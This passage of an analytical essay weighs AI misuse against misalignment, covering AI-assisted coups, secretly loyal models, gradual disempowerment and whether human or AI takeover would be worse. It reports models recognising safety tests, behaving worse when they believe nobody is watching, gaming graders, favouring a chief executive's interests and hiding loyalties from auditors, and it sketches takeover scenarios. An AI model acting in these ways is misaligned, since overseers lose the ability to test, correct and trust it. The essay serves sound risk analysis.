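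Developers can also inspect an AI much more closely than anyone could inspect a suspected plotter. The general whom Tokyo sent to Manchuria in 1931 could not read the plotters' thoughts, but researchers can test a model in thousands of situations and study its internal workings. Anthropic has identified tens of millions of patterns in those workings that correspond to ideas people can understand.

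Inspection has limits, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it. Retraining may not solve this either. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting a reward-seeking model might only teach it what the grader wants in that setting.

Copying makes an AI more dangerous than a human perpetrator in some ways. Mowshowitz observes that people can keep one another in check because each can be in only one place, has to rely on unreliable allies, and eventually dies. Copies of an AI would escape most of these limits. Amodei points out that many AI systems could fail in the same way at once because developers use similar training methods. This weakens the hope that well-behaved systems will restrain the others.

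The same uniformity can help the developers. If they find a dangerous flaw in one copy, they know the others have it, and they can withdraw every copy at once while they still control the computers. The Allies in 1945, by contrast, had to find and try perpetrators individually.

An AI might also need human helpers at first, because somebody has to maintain power stations and computers until robots can do it. Grace adds that AI systems cannot own property or vote, and that people can decide how much access to give them. Wolfgang Kapp depended on people in a similar way, and his 1920 coup in Berlin failed because refusal was widespread. But the organisers of massacres usually found enough people even when some said no. An AI could offer money, or hide its purpose behind ordinary office tasks. Its need for people would still be a real obstacle, but it would shrink as robots improved.

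### A picture or a probability?

A forecaster who accepts Amodei's comparison might try to treat AI as one more state and borrow the rate at which states commit mass killings. Harff's count implied about 0.65 per cent per country per year, so over ten years the chance would be

1 − (1 − 0.0065)^10 ≈ 6.3 per cent.

The result doesn't measure the danger from misaligned AI, though it looks reasonable. The rate comes from governments that humans ran and that other governments of comparable strength could oppose. It would also be the same 6.3 per cent for a friendly AI as for a hostile one, although the adviser worried first about the country's aims. If the forecaster counted only the perpetrators instead of all states, the rate would be 100 per cent, because she would have chosen them for the harm they did.

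In the product b × d × c, the perpetrators bear mainly on c, the chance that a catastrophe follows once a seriously misaligned system is loose. A coalition of the world's largest states took nearly six years to defeat Germany, which counts against assuming that others would quickly stop a powerful agent with harmful aims. But the perpetrators provide almost no evidence about b, the chance that somebody builds such a system. The experiments with o3 and the cheating tests do bear on b, though they concern aims much less dangerous than Hitler's. The absence of rebellious machines in the industrial record still has a likelihood ratio of 1.

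Forecasters who estimate the danger of misaligned AI have to rely on something other than the history of human perpetrators. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises and gives each a rough probability. He first estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent and later raised it to more than 10 per cent. He bases these figures on his judgement of incentives and the difficulty of alignment, and he calls them highly unstable.

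The comparison with perpetrators shows what could happen, but not how likely it is. Amodei's hypothetical security adviser would have much the same problem, since no country like the one in the datacenter has ever existed. She could still try to find out what the country wanted before it became too strong to question.

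## How do misuse and misalignment feed each other, and which would be worse?

Amodei's security adviser worries about what the country of geniuses wants and who might own it. If engineers made the geniuses perfectly obedient, that would settle the first worry but increase the second, because a dictator who owned them could rely on them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the AGI alignment dilemma. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a future system that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task, and they think it could cause a catastrophe either by defying its makers or by doing what they want.

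### The alignment tradeoff

Their case against misaligned AGI starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system can achieve a closed-ended goal like "have fun tonight" and stop, but more power always helps with an open-ended goal like "maximise pleasure", which has no limit in time or space. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, but they don't regard the argument as proven. A system with closed-ended goals, or one that relied on learned habits and made no long-term plans, might be misaligned and still pose less risk. For readers who doubt the whole theory of power-seeking, they argue that we would be alarmed if superintelligent aliens with unknown intentions and the ability to enslave us were on their way to Earth, even if we had no theory of what aliens want.

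The danger from obedient AGI depends on whom it obeys. If it serves the goals of one group, the group's members could use it to subjugate the rest of humanity. The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks this follows from the meaning of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the group could include everyone whose interests count morally, leaving nobody outside it. They think the problem is practical, because a person with enough access can take a system that serves everyone and retrain it to serve only him.

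A badly misaligned system is poorly suited to a plot with many steps, which requires a tool that keeps following orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares the goals people have now, from dynamic alignment, in which it adapts as their goals change. Dynamic alignment gives better protection against an AI takeover, but it is also more useful to a would-be dictator, whose orders will change as his plot unfolds.

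They then ask how particular safety techniques affect misuse.

| Technique | What it does | How it affects misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Rewards answers that people or another AI system rate highly | Makes a model more helpful to everyone, including dangerous users |
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal workings to make it, say, more honest | Can equally make it less honest |
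| Corrigibility | Gets a system to accept correction | The system accepts harmful corrections too |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Makes it harder to trick the model into causing harm |

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which works against the first of these effects. But users often get around the refusals, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove them cheaply. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2022 that constitutional AI, their method of training a model on feedback from another AI system, would make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

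Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a good case that catastrophic misuse would be very difficult without some alignment. It is less clear how much each further improvement in alignment adds to the danger. A state that wanted an obedient army of machines would pay for its own alignment research, so publishing a new technique might only save it time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and say it covers only a few techniques.

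An AGI designed to resist misuse would probably succeed, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it, but it would resist correction just as well if its developers had given it the wrong goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness and about AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a system on the assumption that it may be hostile. They also look for what they call "uniform improvements", social measures that lower one risk without raising the other. Their candidates include slowing the race between developers, having outsiders assess a model before its release, making companies liable for harm, and checking the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing power.

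Some policies do involve a tradeoff. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), independent researchers can study the model's safety, and power is less concentrated. But the company can no longer stop anyone from misusing the model or removing its safeguards.

### A coup that ends in AI control

A plotter may also be wrong about whether his AI is aligned. Forethought's coup report considers a leader who seizes power with systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. Obvious misalignment would deter most plotters, so the danger comes from AI that hides its aims or has learned to please whoever is judging it.

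Such a leader would also find it hard to have people watch his machines. A company that distrusts its AI can ask hundreds of employees and outside auditors to check its work, but a plotter has to hide his plans from those people because most of them would try to stop him. He could set one AI system to watch another, but two systems with similar training may share the same flaw. A coup that depends on replacing soldiers and officials with machines would also remove the people who could help him if the machines turned on him.

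If the machines won and then took orders from him, that would be only weak evidence of their loyalty, because they might still need a human figurehead to deal with foreign governments. The Kwantung Army used one when it made Puyi, the last emperor of China, the nominal ruler of its puppet state in Manchuria.

The risk of betrayal might deter a cautious leader. It would matter less to one who expected prison if he lost office, since he might accept even a small chance of lasting power. Forethought lists another possible motive, the belief that a catastrophe will follow unless one seizes power. Fear of misaligned AI could therefore lead someone to attempt a coup with AI that was itself misaligned.

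A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how safety measures would affect such coups. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone seizes power with AI and, if that happens, a 50 per cent chance that the AI is secretly misaligned and later replaces him.

| | Leader keeps power | AI replaces him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Alignment research halves the chance of hidden misalignment | 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
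| Safeguards halve the chance of a coup | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |

In the table, better alignment turns some of the AI takeovers into lasting dictatorships and leaves the combined total unchanged. It might even raise the total by making plotters more confident. Preventing coups reduces both outcomes. The table leaves out AI takeovers that don't begin with a coup, which are the main reason to work on alignment.

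### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

A leader who loses power to his own AI is hard to classify as a case of misuse or misalignment. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger would count this as an accident, which in that discussion includes misalignment, because the leader's goals no longer matter once he can't achieve them. That describes the outcome fairly but is a poor guide to prevention, because stopping the leader would have worked just as well as fixing the AI.

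David Krueger, who wrote the post, objects to dividing harms into accidents and misuse. To him, "accident" suggests harm that nobody could have foreseen, while "misuse" suggests a villain whose machine did exactly what he intended. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He worries that people who hear only about accidents will ask developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that reward carelessness.

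Steven Byrnes replied that the division is still useful for newcomers. In his experience, they tend to assume that an AI catastrophe must be something a person wanted, even after he has told them repeatedly that he means the opposite. But he agreed that the two labels don't cover everything. Two countries might fight a war with AI systems that did exactly what their generals asked, and humanity might die in the crossfire. Byrnes would not necessarily call that misuse by either side, and neither AI would have disobeyed.

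A deliberately hidden loyalty is a different kind of borderline case because it is both misuse and misalignment. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses "secret loyalty" only for a loyalty that somebody intentionally gave a model and did not disclose. If a company head gives a model such a loyalty to himself and the army then uses that model, he is misusing a tool that does what he asked. The army and most of his own staff face misalignment, because the model has an aim they never intended.

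Kwon and colleagues say in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already give openly available models hidden loyalties that auditors can't find by questioning them. But they think hidden loyalties are in one way easier to defend against than misalignment that emerges by itself, because a hidden loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Few people are in a position to corrupt a leading model, so auditors can check whether it treats any of them differently. A plotter may know about these checks and train the model to pass them, but he also leaves traces in code and training data, and the threat of prison may deter him.

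The plotter may not get the loyalty he wanted either. The post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attempt to make Claude serve Kim Jong Un in conversations about Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions, while it stays helpful and harmless everywhere else. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether such training would change Claude's behavior only on those topics. In an experiment the post describes, models trained on insecure code went on to endorse violence and say that AI should enslave humans. An attempt at misuse could therefore produce misalignment that even the plotter didn't want.

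A model can also become loyal to someone without anyone plotting it. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), researchers asked eight leading models to advise a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. Across 5,757 trials, the models tended to favour the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. This begins as misalignment, but a chief executive who noticed it could then misuse the model.

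### Losing influence without a plot

People might lose control even if nobody staged a coup and no AI rebelled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Companies pay people because they need their work, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend.

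AI could break this connection through a series of sensible decisions, much as cautious governments mobilised in 1914. A company that replaces its staff with better and cheaper AI will beat one that doesn't. Wages then fall, and people lose influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Those companies can use their profits to lobby for more automation and persuade the public to support it, which makes it harder for voters to stop the process.

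In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while most of the economy serves purposes they neither chose nor understand. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems would not be enough, because every system involved might do what its owner asked. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

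They contrast this with the worst political systems of the past. Even regimes that committed genocide depended on people, who kept some influence, and such systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. That dependence did not protect the victims, and the collapse often came too late for them.

Labour's share of income stayed steady through a century of mechanisation, which is evidence against their forecast. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into more complex work, which AI may also be able to do. The industrial record can't settle this, because no machine in it could compete with people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. The criticism is partly convincing, because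 if customers lost their incomes, the economy might struggle to fund ever more capable AI.

If people gradually lost influence, the other two dangers, misuse and misalignment, would grow. A plotter would need fewer people to cooperate, and a misaligned AI might already be running much of what it would otherwise have to seize.

### Would a human or an AI ruler be worse?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson questions whether rule by a person would be better than rule by a machine, as most discussions of AI risk assume. He argues that present models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people because of how they are trained. Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors when they could get away with it, whereas developers reward models for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them much more closely than anyone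 can watch a person.

But typical people and typical models don't take over the world, so what matters is the values of those that would. Davidson is much less certain about the values of future AI than about human values, and this can reverse the comparison. Suppose that values have a score, that scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that only those who score below t would seize power. Their average score is

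μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (t − μ) / σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. In an invented example, people have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and t is −1. Then z is −1 for both, and φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.53. The people who seize power average about −1.5, while the AI systems that seize it average about −2.1, even though AI scores higher overall.

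Davidson draws a graph of this kind but says it isn't quite right, because an agent with excellent long-term goals might still seize power to achieve them. The main restraint on such an agent is its respect for law, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AI defer to people, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

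Seizing power may select for worse traits in humans than in AIs. Davidson expects a person who seized the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Such a person might also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. But a ruler with total security and plenty of everything would have fewer practical reasons to harm anyone. Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AIs to make disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

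He admits that this relies on the character of current chatbots. Future models may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward getting things done rather than kindness, and an AI with those drives might use the future for something people would find worthless. There is some evidence for this worry in the tests on o3, where the later version kept its promise mainly when it believed honesty would score well.

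The LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was largely about extinction. One commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause it, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might have no use for us. Another replied that we have never seen a person with unlimited power, and that Hitler, who needed followers, might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with machines. The first commenter still saw a great difference between that and extinction, since survivors might one day recover their freedom. That hope is weaker if, as the coup report warns, a dictator could use AI to preserve his rule indefinitely.

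The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought that Davidson would be right if alignment turned out to be easy and wrong if it turned out to be hard. This is a serious problem for the essay, because AI takeovers are much more likely if alignment is hard. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and the chance of an AI takeover is 1 per cent if alignment is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard. Then

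20 / (20 + 1) ≈ 95 per cent

of AI takeovers happen where alignment is hard, and there the good manners of today's models tell us little about the AI that takes over. Davidson's point about cruelty survives this objection, since an AI with strange goals would still have no obvious reason to torture anyone. So an AI takeover seems more likely to end in extinction, and a human one more likely to involve deliberate cruelty.

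### Dividing the effort

Governments and companies can make many decisions about safety without settling which takeover would be worse. Let U be the badness of a misuse catastrophe and M the badness of a misalignment catastrophe. A safety measure reduces expected harm by

U × (fall in the chance of misuse) + M × (fall in the chance of misalignment).

Measures that lower one risk without raising the other are a good place to start, because they help however bad misuse and misalignment would be. Which would be worse matters only when a measure lowers one risk and raises the other. For example, a policy that cut the chance of misuse by 1 percentage point and raised that of misalignment by half a point would be worth adopting unless misalignment was more than twice as bad as misuse.

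The rest of the budget should go where it prevents the most harm, even if the evidence there is weaker. Officials can learn from history how plotters recruit soldiers and what stops them, so they can predict the effect of a safeguard against coups with some confidence. They have no comparable record for misaligned AI, which could tempt them to fund only what they understand. Suppose their best estimate is that the next $10 million would lower either the chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points or the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 0.5. Misalignment should then get the money unless a misuse catastrophe would be more than two and a half times as bad. If they can't make even a rough estimate, it makes sense to fund experiments that would help them make one.

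Work against a sudden AI takeover has to come before a model's release, while some work against misuse can continue afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that misuse depends heavily on who has access to AI and who monitors them, and a government can keep changing that after release. A government can do very little once a hostile system is powerful enough to defeat every defence.

Efforts to prevent misuse and misalignment also don't have to compete for the same money. According to figures that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite, at most about 2 per cent of publications on AI are about safety. Governments and companies could expand both efforts by moving a little funding from research that makes AI more powerful.
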